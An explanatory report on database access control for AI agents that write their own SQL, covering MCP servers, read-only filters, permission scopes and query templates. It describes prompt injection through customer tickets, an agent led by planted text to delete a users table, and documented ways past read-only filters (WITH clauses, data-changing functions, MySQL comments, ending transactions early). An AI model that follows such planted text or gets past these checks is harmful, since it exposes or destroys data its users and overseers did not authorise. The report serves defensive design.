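# Access control for AI agents that write their own database queries

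## How AI agents query databases, and why their queries cannot be listed in advance

Access control determines who may read or change which data in a computer system. Databases have had it for decades, and it developed around requests that programmers wrote and tested beforehand. Companies now let AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions, answer employees' questions by writing and running database queries as the questions come in. Turning a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard database query language, is called text-to-SQL. Usually nobody reads such a query before it runs, so whoever sets the access rules has to set them for queries that have not been written yet.

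Agents already make a good part of the queries on some systems. In a comment that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published in July, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells software monitoring tools, said agents make nearly 20% of the company's monthly interactive queries.

### Tables, queries and rights

A relational database keeps its data in tables. In PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, a page from the manual of a widely used open-source database, a table is a named collection of rows, and all rows of a table have the same named columns. Take a small company with three tables:

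| Table | One row for each | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| employees | employee | emp_id, name, department, region, salary |
| sales | sale | sale_id, emp_id, amount, region |
| tickets | customer request | ticket_id, customer_id, body |

North's sales come to 400,000 and South's to 600,000. The Design department has five people, who earn 50, 52, 54, 56 and 88 thousand. Customers write the text in the body column of tickets, so anyone who can open a ticket can add text to the database.

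The user manages the North region. Company policy lets this manager see only the sales recorded for North. It also lets the manager see average salaries, but not any individual's salary.

A query is a request to the database. This one returns North's total:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE region = 'North';
```

SELECT specifies what to return, FROM names the table, and WHERE sets a condition that a row must meet to be included. SUM is an aggregate, which PostgreSQL's *Aggregate Functions* defines as a function that computes a single result from several rows. Counts, averages, maximums and minimums are also aggregates. The average Design salary is 60 thousand, although nobody in Design earns that amount.

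The sales table has no column for the seller's department, so a query for sales by department has to match each sale with the employee who has the same emp_id. Matching rows this way is called a join. A query can join several tables or, as PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables* notes, join a table with itself.

Rights in a database belong to roles. A role can stand for one user or a group, and one role can be a member of another. The GRANT command gives rights to a role. For example, `GRANT SELECT ON sales TO managers` lets every member of "managers" read the sales table. According to PostgreSQL's *GRANT* documentation, a role holds the rights granted to it directly, those of the roles it belongs to, and those that everyone has. GRANT can apply to a whole table or to particular columns, but not to particular rows.

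### From the question to the database and back

A manager types "How much did my region sell?" into a company assistant. The agent behind the assistant often reaches the database through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. This protocol has become a common way to connect models to other software. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined two public collections with 10,862 MCP servers and identified 272 that work with SQL databases.

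The agent's application first requests a list of the server's tools. Each entry has a name, usually a description, and the form of input the tool accepts. The tools are "model-controlled" under the Model Context Protocol specification, meaning the model can find and call them by itself, based on the conversation so far. For example, a server might offer a tool named "query" that accepts any SQL text. The model writes the SELECT statement above, and the application sends it as the argument of a tool call.

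The next step depends on the server's configuration. According to Ma and colleagues, the server typically takes a database address, username and password from its configuration, uses them to open a connection, and forwards the SQL. The database checks the rights of the account on that connection, runs the query and returns the rows. The server passes the rows to the model as the result of the tool call. The model reads "400000" and gives the manager a sentence containing that number.

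The manager's identity did not reach the database. The database checked the server's account, which is often a service account that all users share. It receives the identity of the person who typed the question only if someone has built a way to pass it along the whole path.

The tool call is not much more informative. Since the July 2026 version of the protocol, the message has carried the tool's name in a header, so a gateway (a checkpoint on the network) can permit or refuse calls by reading the header alone, as Model Context Protocol explains. That helps when a tool does one thing, but a tool named "query" has the same header for every query. If the model had left out the WHERE condition, the header would have been the same, but the result would have been 1,000,000. The manager could then have subtracted North's 400,000 to get South's figure.

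One question can also lead to several queries. If the database rejects the SQL, the specification advises applications to pass the error to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. The second query may look quite different from the first.

### Where an ordinary application keeps its checks

In a conventional web application, developers write the queries, and colleagues can review them before release. Zhang, Bali and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Database Access-Control Policies From Web Applications*, give a compact example, a page that shows the grades for a university course. The program runs two queries:

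1. It looks up the role that the logged-in user has in the course. If there is none, or if the user is not an instructor, the program stops with an error.
2. It fetches all the grades for the course.

Both queries have fixed wording with blanks for the user's number and the course's number. A visitor's input can fill a blank but cannot change the rest of the query.

Only the program's code between the two queries restricts the second one to instructors. The database does not enforce this restriction, so an agent that can reach the grades table can write the second query without running the first. Oracle (2026) makes the general point that agents can inspect a database's structure and write SQL directly, which bypasses the application and its checks. Oracle sells checks that run inside the database, so the company has an interest in this diagnosis, but the grade-sheet program supports it.

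It is hard to determine what an application permits even when its queries are fixed. Zhang and colleagues wrote access policies by hand for existing applications and found the work tedious and error-prone. They then built a tool that runs an application repeatedly with varied inputs and records which queries it issues under which conditions. The extracted policies revealed errors in the handwritten ones, including some that would have shown sensitive data to the wrong people. The tool is not guaranteed to find every query, but it can explore a program that issues queries from a limited number of places. An agent that writes its own queries has no such program to explore. According to Jerry Nixon in Microsoft's *Considering NL2SQL?* (2026), its queries are shaped by the prompt, the description of the database, the conversation, the data retrieved so far and the model's training.

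### Why a list of queries cannot work

Someone might still hope to collect the queries that agents are likely to write, review them once, and refuse the rest. The example database has only 12 columns, and a query can include or omit each of them. Leaving aside the query that selects nothing, that makes

$$2^{12} - 1 = 4{,}095$$

selections. Now add ten yes-or-no conditions, such as "the region is North" or "the amount is over 1,000". A query can require a condition, require its opposite or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and with the column selections about 242 million queries. Ten conditions is an arbitrary stopping point, too, since "salary over 50,000" and "salary over 50,001" are already two. Joins add more. And a query can contain another query where a value would stand, for instance to find everyone who earns the maximum salary, and the inner query can contain a further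 one. There is no longest query, so there is no complete list.

These queries cannot be listed in advance, even though many are pointless and many are equivalent to one another. A reviewer would need a way to recognise that a new query is equivalent to an approved one, and no procedure can do that in every case for SQL in general.

It doesn't help much either that people tend to ask similar questions. As Nixon points out, the same model can write different queries for the same question about the same database. Suppose the manager of the North region asks, "How much did my region sell?" The question has at least two reasonable translations. One adds up the sales recorded for North. The other joins sales to employees and adds up what North's staff sold. If someone based in North has made a sale in South, the second query includes a sale that the manager is not allowed to see, even though the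 question was ordinary and the translation reasonable.

Models also select more data than they were asked for. In *Access control for AI agents on Rails*, Platonov and Turner (2026) describe an assistant in their company's application that had permission to read the database but not to change it. When it was asked for the active peer-review assignments, its results included the written feedback, the scores and a column of reviewers' names.

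The protocol's specification recommends that a human be able to refuse tool calls, which could let a person approve each query before it runs. Nixon thinks reviewing every query is unrealistic because users would need to know both SQL and the structure of the data, and tired users would approve bad queries. His article ends by promoting a Microsoft product that builds the SQL itself from a few fields the model fills in, but his objection still seems right for someone like the North manager, who used the assistant to avoid writing SQL.

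### What a rule has to do instead

Access can be controlled even when the number of possible queries is unlimited. If a role has no right to read the tickets table, PostgreSQL rejects every query from that role that reads it, including forms nobody has thought of yet, because the rule applies to the data rather than to the wording of the query. A deny-list blocks forbidden words or statements and lets everything else through, so it can miss a query written in a form that nobody anticipated.

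The manager's rules are harder because GRANT alone is too coarse for them. If the manager can read the sales table, they can see South's sales as well as North's. If they can read the salary column, they can see all five Design salaries, but if they can't read it, they can't compute the average either. Allowing the column only inside an average would not be enough, because a query for the average salary where emp_id matches one employee returns that employee's salary.

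Access rules must therefore refuse forbidden queries and allow permitted ones, even when the rules' author never saw those queries. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) adds that the decision must depend on what a query does with the data, regardless of how the database runs it. Databases rearrange a query's steps to run it faster, and this can change the record of how the answer was produced. In one of the paper's examples, that record has four entries under one arrangement and three under another, although the answer is the same. A rule that counted those entries might permit a query one day and refuse it the next.

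### Whose idea the query was

An agent may follow instructions in the data it reads as well as those from the manager, because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes models as a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". Prompt injection is text in the data that an agent follows as if it were an instruction. Even without a database account, a customer of the example company could end a complaint about a late delivery by asking any assistant reading it to look up the staff's salaries as well. When the manager asks for a summary of the week's tickets, the agent reads that request too, and its next query may look up the salaries.

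A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its rights on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler (a program that translates other programs) at a company selling computer time. Users could choose a file where the compiler would store debugging notes. One user chose the company's billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills because it had the right to write there, even though the user did not.

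Like the compiler, an agent with a database connection can be tricked into misusing its privileges. Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with an MCP server that was meant only for reading reports but whose database account had administrative rights. Planted text led the agent's workflow to choose an administrative command, which deleted a table of users' contact details. The log recorded a valid account using its administrative rights, and nothing marked the command as unusual for a reporting server. The NCSC suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". For a database, this means setting access rules where a confused model cannot change them.

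### Four questions for every query

For any query an agent writes, the rules have to answer four questions.

1. **Whose rights apply?** The same SQL can be fine for the head of sales and forbidden for the North manager. If both reach the database through one account, and nothing else on the connection identifies the person who asked, no rule inside the database can treat them differently.
2. **Which data may the query read?** For the manager this means North's rows in the sales table, and a salary column that is open for some purposes and closed for others.
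3. **What may it combine?** Permission to read two things separately does not always include permission to put them together. Summers gives the case of a financial firm whose analyst may use advisory data and trading data, but may not join them, because the combination invites insider trading. The average salary belongs here as well: the manager may see five salaries merged into one number, but not one salary alone.
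4. **Where may the answer go?** The Design average is harmless on the manager's screen and out of place in a reply to a customer's ticket. A survey of privacy in agents, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), separates access control, which decides what data an agent can reach, from information-flow control, which follows the data afterwards and limits where it can travel. A query can satisfy every rule about reading and still supply the text that the agent then sends to the wrong person.

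## Why filters on the text of a query fail

Many MCP servers offer a "read-only mode", in which an agent can read data but not change it. The server often enforces this with a filter that checks each query's SQL before the database receives it. Some filters only search for forbidden words, while others analyse the whole structure of the query. Security researchers have found ways to bypass both kinds.

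### Four kinds of filter

A keyword deny-list refuses any query that contains a word such as DELETE or DROP. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes a text-to-SQL system that blocks nine kinds of statement in the "unlikely scenario" that the model writes one. The list omits GRANT, which changes who can read what. A simple word search also refuses harmless queries. If the manager asks which customers want to delete their accounts, the agent may search the tickets for "delete", and the filter will refuse the query even though the word is only a search term.

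A first-word check lets a query through only if it begins with a permitted word, usually SELECT. It stops other commands at the start of the text, even ones its author never thought of, but ignores the rest, which may contain a second statement. In PostgreSQL, even a single query can begin with WITH, which introduces an intermediate result, and delete rows while producing that result.

More thorough filters use a parser, a program that turns the text into a syntax tree. The tree for the query about North's sales has SELECT at the top and branches for the sum, the sales table and the condition on the region. The tree distinguishes search terms from commands, and two statements produce two trees. A filter can then check the statement type by accepting only a single tree with SELECT at the top, but this check misses a deletion further down the tree.

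The strictest filters check the whole parse tree and reject anything that is not on an allow-list. gokiwitech's *pgwarden-mcp*, an MCP server for PostgreSQL, allows only listed tables and columns and a few kinds of statement. It also rejects any query whose references it cannot fully resolve, which rules out some harmless SQL, such as a row limit written as a calculation instead of a number. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that deny-lists and allow-lists may be incomplete or outdated, and that they make an agent less useful.

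If each filter worked exactly as intended, they would treat five queries on the example database like this:

| What the query does | Keyword deny-list | First-word check | Statement type | Whole-tree allow-list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the sales table | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Searches tickets for the word "delete" | Refuses | Allows | Allows | Allows if the table is listed |
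| Begins with WITH and deletes sales along the way | Refuses | Allows if WITH is permitted | Allows | Refuses |
| Calls a function that changes data | Allows unless the function is listed | Allows | Allows | Refuses unless the function is listed |
| Lists every employee's salary | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows if the column is listed |

### How read-only modes have failed

Filters also have bugs in practice. In *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, a talk at a German security conference, Hildebrand (2026) reported flaws in 18 of 19 "read-only" SQL MCP servers, each found within 30 minutes.

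A deny-list lets through any input it doesn't list. The PostgreSQL server from Amazon Web Services (AWS) had this flaw. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that an incomplete list of forbidden inputs could let crafted SQL change data in read-only mode. The list blocked a command that changes settings but missed a function with the same effect, according to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*.

AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a more serious flaw in the same server, which could let an attacker run operating-system commands on the database's machine if the server's role had very high privileges. An attacker could exploit either flaw without an account by planting SQL in content that an authorised user's agent would later process. AWS fixed both in version 1.1.7, which HOL dates to 25 June 2026, more than two months before the bulletins appeared.

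A SELECT query can call functions, some of which change data or end other users' sessions. ExecuteAutomation's database server checked only that a query began with SELECT. According to OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, this check missed such functions and any further statements in the same text.

An allow-list of functions can work only if the filter applies it to every part of a query. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) reports that Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 did not apply its list to functions in the FROM clause, so attackers could read files on the server. The entry rates the flaw's severity 9.2 out of 10.

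The later pgwarden-mcp is a modified version of Postgres MCP Pro. gokiwitech claims that a bug in its added filter makes the server refuse queries rather than run them. That is plausible when the filter detects something it can't interpret, but it doesn't cover a check that skips part of the query, as the one in Postgres MCP Pro did. The project's documentation describes another exception as the most serious hole found. A second statement in the same text could escape both the row limit and the masking of personal data. The server now accepts only one statement at a time.

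A filter and a database can also interpret the same text differently. In AWS's MySQL server, comments inside the SQL could get a statement past the read-only check, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026). Databases normally ignore comments, which are notes for human readers, but MySQL executes the contents of some specially marked ones. afiqsazlan's *laravel-mcp-safe-sql* copies MySQL's comment rules exactly, "because every divergence is a bypass". For Microsoft's SQL Server, mbentham's *SqlAugur* uses Microsoft's own parser, which should remove most of the differences if the parser and database versions are compatible.

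Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL ran the agent's query inside a read-only transaction and did not examine its text. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as a unit, and PostgreSQL blocks changes to stored data inside a read-only one. But the server accepted several statements in one query. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that a query could end the transaction early and then make any change the account's rights allowed.

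A researcher had reported this flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Anthropic fixed the code in its repository in May 2025 and archived the server the same day. When Datadog Security Labs published its findings in August, the package on npm, a public software registry, still had the flaw and was getting 21,000 downloads a week.

Downloads then rose. Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* page later listed 61,057 a week. Pauly's *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs* reports that monthly downloads tripled in five months, from 100,059 in November 2025 to 312,391. These figures include repeated and automated installations, so they don't show how many companies use the server.

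*SQL Query Engine* (2026) also sets its PostgreSQL connection to read-only and calls this "a hard boundary". This is firmer than an instruction in a prompt, but it works only if the agent's SQL cannot end the transaction or change the setting.

### Read-only does not mean confidential

Even a flawless read-only filter would let the agent run this query:

```sql
SELECT name, salary FROM employees;
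```

The query changes no data, so the read-only filter correctly allows it. But it returns every employee's salary, and the manager of the North region is not allowed to see individual salaries. A read-only rule prevents changes to data but doesn't control who can see it. Running the query would put the salaries in the model's input and the chat history, and perhaps in logs.

Akamai, an internet security company, describes an MCP server for the Apache Pinot database that checked only that a query's text began with SELECT, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could query any table. StarTree has since added an optional login, which reduces the danger, but the weak check remained in the code.

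The company could use a stricter filter that hides the salary column, but the filter would have to check a query's conditions as well as its results. A query for the names of Design staff who earn more than 80,000 returns one name and no salary, yet it reveals who earns the most in Design. pgwarden-mcp therefore also rejects queries that filter or sort by a hidden column. It rejects calculations on hidden columns too, so the manager couldn't get the average salary, even though company policy allows it. An exception for averages would again let the manager learn one employee's salary by requesting an average over that employee alone.

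Rules about rows cause a similar problem. With pgwarden-mcp, the company can require every query on the sales table to include a condition that specifies the region. The server checks that the condition is there but not which region it names, and it has no information about who is asking, so it accepts a query for South as well as one for North. gokiwitech says the requirement prevents accidents but "stops nothing that is trying".

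A filter can do better if it uses the user's identity. *GROUND* (2026) describes a text-to-SQL system for business data in which each user may see only certain dealers. Its filter checks that the query includes the condition limiting the user to those dealers and does not widen it. To do this reliably, the filter has to detect every way SQL can widen a condition, so it can make the same kinds of mistake as a read-only filter.

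Hiding tables from the model is weaker still. *DRL* (2026) describes a program that sits between a model and a database, checks the first word of each query, and limits how many table descriptions the model receives. The paper warns that this limit applies to the model's input and not to the database connection. A model given descriptions of five tables can still write a query for a sixth, and the database will run it if the account can read that table.

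### What filters do well

A developer can add a filter with little effort, and usually without changing the database, which is useful when the database belongs to another team or supplier.

Filters can also explain a refusal before the database does any work. PostgreSQL may report only that the role has no permission for a table, while the error in pgwarden-mcp identifies the column at fault and suggests a correction. When a query fails a check, *GROUND* gives the model a list of the problems and allows up to three revisions. But if the filter is a deny-list, an agent that revises its query just to finish its task may find a wording that the list doesn't cover, even when no attacker is involved.

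Filters can also limit the size of results. pgwarden-mcp adds a limit of 500 rows to queries that have none and by default reduces any limit above 5,000 to 5,000. *SQL Query Engine* returns at most 50 rows by default, and the model receives only three of them when it evaluates a result.

A limit on the number of rows returned does not necessarily reduce the database's work, since a query that adds up a billion sales returns a single row. *DRL* therefore gets the database's plan for running a query, and rejects the query if the plan involves reading a large table from beginning to end. *GROUND* flags questions about a period of time when the SQL has no date condition. A time limit can stop the slow queries that such checks miss.

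These limits prevent overload and accidental mass exports, but they do little to protect small amounts of sensitive data. The five Design salaries fit within 50 rows, and the query for them takes almost no time. UpGuard, a security company, notes that the MCP server DBHub has a read-only mode, row limits and timeouts, but still considers it more likely to expose data than servers that only wrap public services.

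### AWS's advice on database roles

AWS recommends relying on the database instead, with the deny-list as a second layer. Both bulletins about its PostgreSQL server say that "the strongest control" is a separate database role with only the privileges the server needs. The role should not be an administrator's, because administrator roles bypass row-level security (database rules about which rows each user can see) and can read stored credentials. For an agent that only reads, AWS advises making the role's transactions read-only and granting it the rights to connect, use the necessary schemas (named groups of tables), and run SELECT on their tables.

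AWS is blunter in its MySQL bulletin, where it calls the read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and the MySQL user's permissions "the effective boundary". This advice shifts responsibility to customers, who choose those permissions, but developers of other filters agree with it. gokiwitech tells users to set up a restricted role regardless of the filter's settings, and afiqsazlan describes *laravel-mcp-safe-sql* as "defense in depth, not a sandbox".

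Filtering a query's text is risky mainly because a query the filter misses can expose other customers' data. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) compares two ways to separate tenants, the customers whose data shares a database. If the database enforces the separation, a query that bypasses the application's code produces an error. If only the application enforces it, using an account that can read everything, the same bypass exposes every tenant's data.

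Restricting a role's rights does not prevent every attack. The Anthropic server, for example, reused connections for different users, and Datadog Security Labs showed that a query could change a connection's settings so that the next user's queries failed. The fix was to accept one statement per call and close the connection afterwards. A restricted role may also gain rights through functions, because PostgreSQL by default lets every role run newly created functions, and some functions run with their owner's rights instead of the caller's.

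AWS's recipe also grants SELECT on whole schemas, which may be more than a particular user should have. The example company keeps salaries in the same table as names and departments, so an agent using such a role could read every salary, even though it could not delete any sales records.

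## Where fixed permission scopes and ready-made queries fall short

A database role that can read only certain tables, like the one AWS recommends, has a permission scope, which is a set of rights that an administrator fixes when deploying the agent. A scope's advantage over a filter is that it holds however the agent words its queries. But the administrator has to choose it before anyone has asked the agent a question.

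### Three requests and one scope

Suppose the manager of the North region asks the company's assistant three things in one morning. Company policy allows all of them.

| Request | Columns it needs |
|---|---|
| "How much did my region sell?" | region and amount, in sales |
| "What is the average salary in Design?" | department and salary, in employees |
| "What are customers complaining about?" | body, in tickets |

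A scope that covers these requests has to include five columns, or all 12 if the administrator grants whole tables. No single request needs more than two. The scope therefore lets the agent query salaries while it is reading tickets, even if the instruction to do so was planted in a ticket.

The administrator could remove the employees table from the scope, but then the question about the average salary would fail along with the planted instruction. Splitting the assistant into three agents with one table each works for these requests, but not for "How much did each department's staff sell?", which needs both sales and employees. As with GRANT, no choice of tables and columns hides South's sales from the manager.

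Agents that do other kinds of work have the same problem. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. One common type of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. Summarising one repository's open issues takes only two tools, both read-only. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented a reported attack in which planted text led an agent to publish private code. But the same token would block the assistant if the user next asked it to fix a failing build, which requires write access.

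The assistant could start with a narrow scope and ask the user to approve each extension. This adds little protection if users approve almost everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts.

### Setting the scope again for each task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much a separate scope for each task would help and how much it would block. The dataset has 600 invented requests to a fictional company, each labeled with the permissions it needs, out of 15. Riskier permissions count for more points, up to three each, so an agent with all 15 scores 31.

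Limiting each department's agent to what its work might ever need removed 27.9% of this exposure. Adding a small language model that read each request and predicted the necessary permissions raised the figure to 84.4%, but that includes permissions the model was wrong to withhold. The model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test requests. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do so in fewer than 10% of requests, and none of the tested settings met that limit.

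The 84.4% result is less encouraging for databases. Permission to read the database, one of the 15 permissions, accounted for a quarter of the model's unnecessary grants, and it is not divided into narrower permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) explains that every permission has to match a credential that a company could issue, such as a database access certificate. Even a correct prediction for the question about North's sales would therefore let the agent read everything the credential covers.

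*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which a company can limit an agent, including the tools it can use and the arguments it passes to them. With a general "query" tool, only limits on the arguments have much effect.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the arguments an agent can pass to its tools. A separate language model writes a policy for each task using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text planted in a ticket cannot influence the policy. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, the policy can require the agent to look up the transactions first and then pay only a sender and an amount that it found there.

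These policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on one benchmark, even when the agent was fully hijacked. They also ruled out 62–85% on a second benchmark, which had longer tasks. That was about twice as many as a list of permitted tools ruled out. Agents completed almost as many tasks with the policies as without them. For an agent that writes SQL, though, the policy would need a check that can interpret a query, and that check could make the same mistakes as a filter.

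Parkinson and colleagues propose putting a price on extra rights. An agent would start with few rights and borrow more for a limited time, paying from a budget that refills. The price would rise as the agent approached a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data outside, all in one session. It includes the multiplier

$$s = \frac{1}{1 - \varphi}$$

where φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the session would contain. Reading tickets gives φ = 1/3 and s = 1.5. Reading salaries as well gives φ = 2/3 and s = 3. Email to outsiders would complete the combination, so the system would refuse it at any price. Giving up the right to read tickets would not lower φ, because their text would still be in the model's input. The authors have not yet tested how well this works, and someone would still have to set the prices.

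### What published database servers ask for

This dilemma doesn't yet arise for many published servers, because their instructions request rights that their code never uses. Ma and colleagues identified 272 SQL servers and obtained the code for 254 of them; the other 18 were private or unavailable.

For each server they compared two things. One was the authority that its documentation requests, in setup instructions, grant statements and connection settings. The other was the set of operations in its code, which they identified from the SQL text, the parts that build queries and the calls to the database. They sorted both into the same three classes:

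- **Read** covers queries that only return data.
- **Write** covers changes to the data.
- **Admin** covers changes to tables and roles, and unrestricted access.

A server counted as over-provisioned if its documentation requested a higher privilege class than its code needed, and 207 servers (81.5%) did. Of the 47 servers that explicitly requested root, superuser or all privileges, 31 contained only SELECT and INSERT operations. One server recommended a superuser account although it only read three tables of metadata.

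Ma and colleagues also found credentials written directly into the code of 46 servers, or 18.1%. After excluding placeholders and examples that could not work, they counted 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings. Anyone who can read such code can copy the credentials and connect to the database directly, without going through the server, if the database accepts connections from them.

The 81.5% describes the permissions requested in the documentation, and some companies will have granted less. The figure could also be too high or too low. When a server forwards whatever SQL the agent writes, its code doesn't show which operations it will perform, so it may appear to need fewer permissions than it does, which would inflate the figure. The figure also misses some excess, because a server that reads one table but requests the right to read all of them does not count as over-provisioned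 when both permissions are in the read class. This kind of excess matters more for confidentiality.

### A ceiling for each server process

The remedy that Ma and colleagues built is MAP, short for MCP-Aware Privilege Enforcement. It limits each server separately, even if several servers share one powerful database account. It works as follows:

1. When deploying a server, an administrator gives its process (the running program) a ceiling of read, write or admin. MAP recognises the process by details such as its program name and the user it runs under.
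2. MAP keeps a record of the process on the host, the machine where it runs. When the process ends, MAP cancels the record, so a later program with the same process number does not inherit the ceiling.
3. Whenever the process sends data, a check in the host's operating system determines whether the data is a query going to a known database. Other traffic passes.
4. The check reads the first keyword of the SQL. SELECT counts as read. INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE count as write, and CREATE, DROP, ALTER and TRUNCATE as admin. Any other first word also counts as admin.
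5. If the query's class is above the ceiling, sending fails and the database never receives the query. Otherwise, the database receives it and checks the account's rights as usual.

Suppose the example company gives its reporting server a read ceiling. A query that deletes the sales table now fails, even if the server's account has administrative rights. The query for North's total passes, but so does a query for every employee's name and salary, because MAP does not control which tables a SELECT may read. It also cannot treat the manager and the head of sales differently, since everyone who uses a server process shares its ceiling.

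Step 4 checks only a query's first word, so a read ceiling blocks harmless queries that begin with WITH but allows a SELECT that calls a function to change data. The tests covered eight operations with varied spacing and capital letters, but not such functions. MAP also lets through any message to the database in a format it doesn't decode. But because the check runs outside the server, an attacker who takes over the server's process doesn't automatically control the check.

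Ma and colleagues got 123 of the 254 servers to run. The servers' legitimate operations still worked under MAP, and the database's logs contained no trace of the operations MAP had denied. MAP added 28 microseconds (4.4%) to the average query time and 725 microseconds (almost 40%) to the 99th percentile. The manager would not notice these delays, because a language model takes far longer to write a query. Median throughput fell by 13.6%, from 1,418 to 1,225 queries a second, which could matter on a busy database.

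The design assumes that the MCP server and the database run on the same host, and all the tests used local databases. Many companies instead rent a database that runs on a provider's machines.

Giving each server its own database account, with only the rights it needs, would also stop the deletion and could limit which tables the server reads. Ma and colleagues call this "a strong baseline" but point out that it requires coordination between the server, the deployment and the database. MAP seems most useful where several servers already share an account that is hard to split.

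### Queries that someone reviews beforehand

A company can stop a model from writing SQL at all, rather than limit the SQL it writes. A developer writes a few queries with blanks, someone reviews them, and the agent chooses a query and fills in the blanks. This is close to how an ordinary web application works, except that a language model chooses the query.

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, an MCP server, offers prebuilt tools, some of which run any SQL, and custom tools that contain a fixed query. On the documentation page *Tools*, Google calls it "highly dangerous" to let a model run arbitrary queries in production, and considers the prebuilt tools safe mainly while a developer is supervising. Yet Google also offers a tool for its hosted databases that, according to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, can run any valid SQL statement, including those that change tables and permissions.

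A custom tool for the example company might contain this query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE region = $1;
```

The agent supplies a value for `$1`, and the Toolbox passes it to the database separately from the query. If the value contains SQL, the database still treats it as a region name, so it cannot change what the query does.

The query can still leak data. If the manager asks, "How does my region compare with South?", the model may call the tool once for each region and receive South's 600,000, even though the manager has done nothing improper and the template has worked as written. A template that returns one customer's tickets can leak in the same way. If the company offers it in a customer service chat and the model chooses the customer number, one customer can get another's tickets by asking for them.

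A list of allowed values does not solve this. The Toolbox can reject every region except North, but then the head of sales needs a different tool. If the list contains both regions, the manager can get both totals.

What works is to take the choice away from the model. The Toolbox has authenticated parameters, which it fills from the user's sign-in token, a signed record of who has logged in. If the token contains the employee number, the query can look up the region:

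```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales
WHERE region = (SELECT region FROM employees WHERE emp_id = $1);
```

This returns 400,000 for the manager, regardless of the question or any planted instruction. Any other employee with access to the tool would get the total for their own region, so the company still has to decide who may use it. The database also receives the query from the Toolbox's account, so if a developer forgets the condition in the next template, nothing else restricts the rows.

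Some ready-made queries leave a blank for a table or column name. Google warns that these blanks are prone to SQL injection, in which the value filled in changes the query itself, and advises restricting them to a list of allowed values. Even without an injection, a query that accepts any table and any columns would let the agent read names and salaries from an employees table, so a reviewer can tell little in advance about what data the query will return.

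Templates handle average salaries better than text filters do. A template can compute a department's average without accepting an employee number as input, though a department with one employee would still need an exception because the average would reveal that person's salary.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes a stricter version, in which query results never go back to the model. Because the agent never reads the tickets, text planted in one cannot influence it, but the agent can't summarise the complaints either.

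### How many templates it would take

Li, Mimno and Jo offer some support for templates in *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026). They collected 20,489 queries for 376 databases, mostly from text-to-SQL benchmarks, and replaced the names and values with placeholders to count the different structures that remained.

| Share of queries covered | Structures needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 50% | 140 |
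| 70% | 605 |
| 90% | 2,565 |
| 100% | 4,587 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a few hundred templates would cover the vast majority of queries, and suggest that templates could be safer and easier to audit. This seems to overstate the coverage, since 605 structures leave out 30% of the queries. The last tenth of the queries, about 2,050, needed 2,022 structures, almost one per query.

These structures also don't specify the table or column. One of the two most common selects a column from a table where another column equals some text, which could return a list of North's employees or the salary of a named person. A reviewer who cares about access has to approve the tables and columns too, which takes many more templates per structure. But a single company only has to cover its own databases, and its employees may ask a narrower range of questions than the benchmarks contain, so the totals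 aren't a direct estimate of its workload.

A more flexible method lets the model assemble a query from a fixed set of choices. *LuthorSQL* (2026) describes a grammar in which the model picks tables, columns and operations from lists, and takes filter values only from the question or the database. If the model always chose correctly, this grammar could answer 1,280 of the questions in a benchmark (83.4%). The rest needed things such as nested queries or unusual expressions, and the system passes them to an agent that can write any query. That is reasonable for a system meant to save time, but it would fail as access control because about one question in six would bypass the grammar's limits.

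### Semantic layers

A semantic layer is software that gives an agent predefined measures and dimensions to query instead of tables. A measure, called a metric in some products, is a calculation such as total sales. A dimension is a property used to group or filter the results, such as region. The agent picks a measure and some dimensions, and the software writes the SQL. One definition of total sales can answer many questions, while templates might need a separate query for each.

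In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) compared the semantic layer made by their employer, dbt Labs, with SQL that the model writes itself. They asked 11 questions about an insurance database, 20 times each, using two models from early 2026. The layer could not answer three of the questions because they required joins across too many tables.

| Questions | Semantic layer, both models | Free SQL, Sonnet 4.6 | Free SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex |
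|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 that the layer covered | 100% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| The 3 that it did not | 0% | 70.0% | 100% |
| All 11 | 72.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

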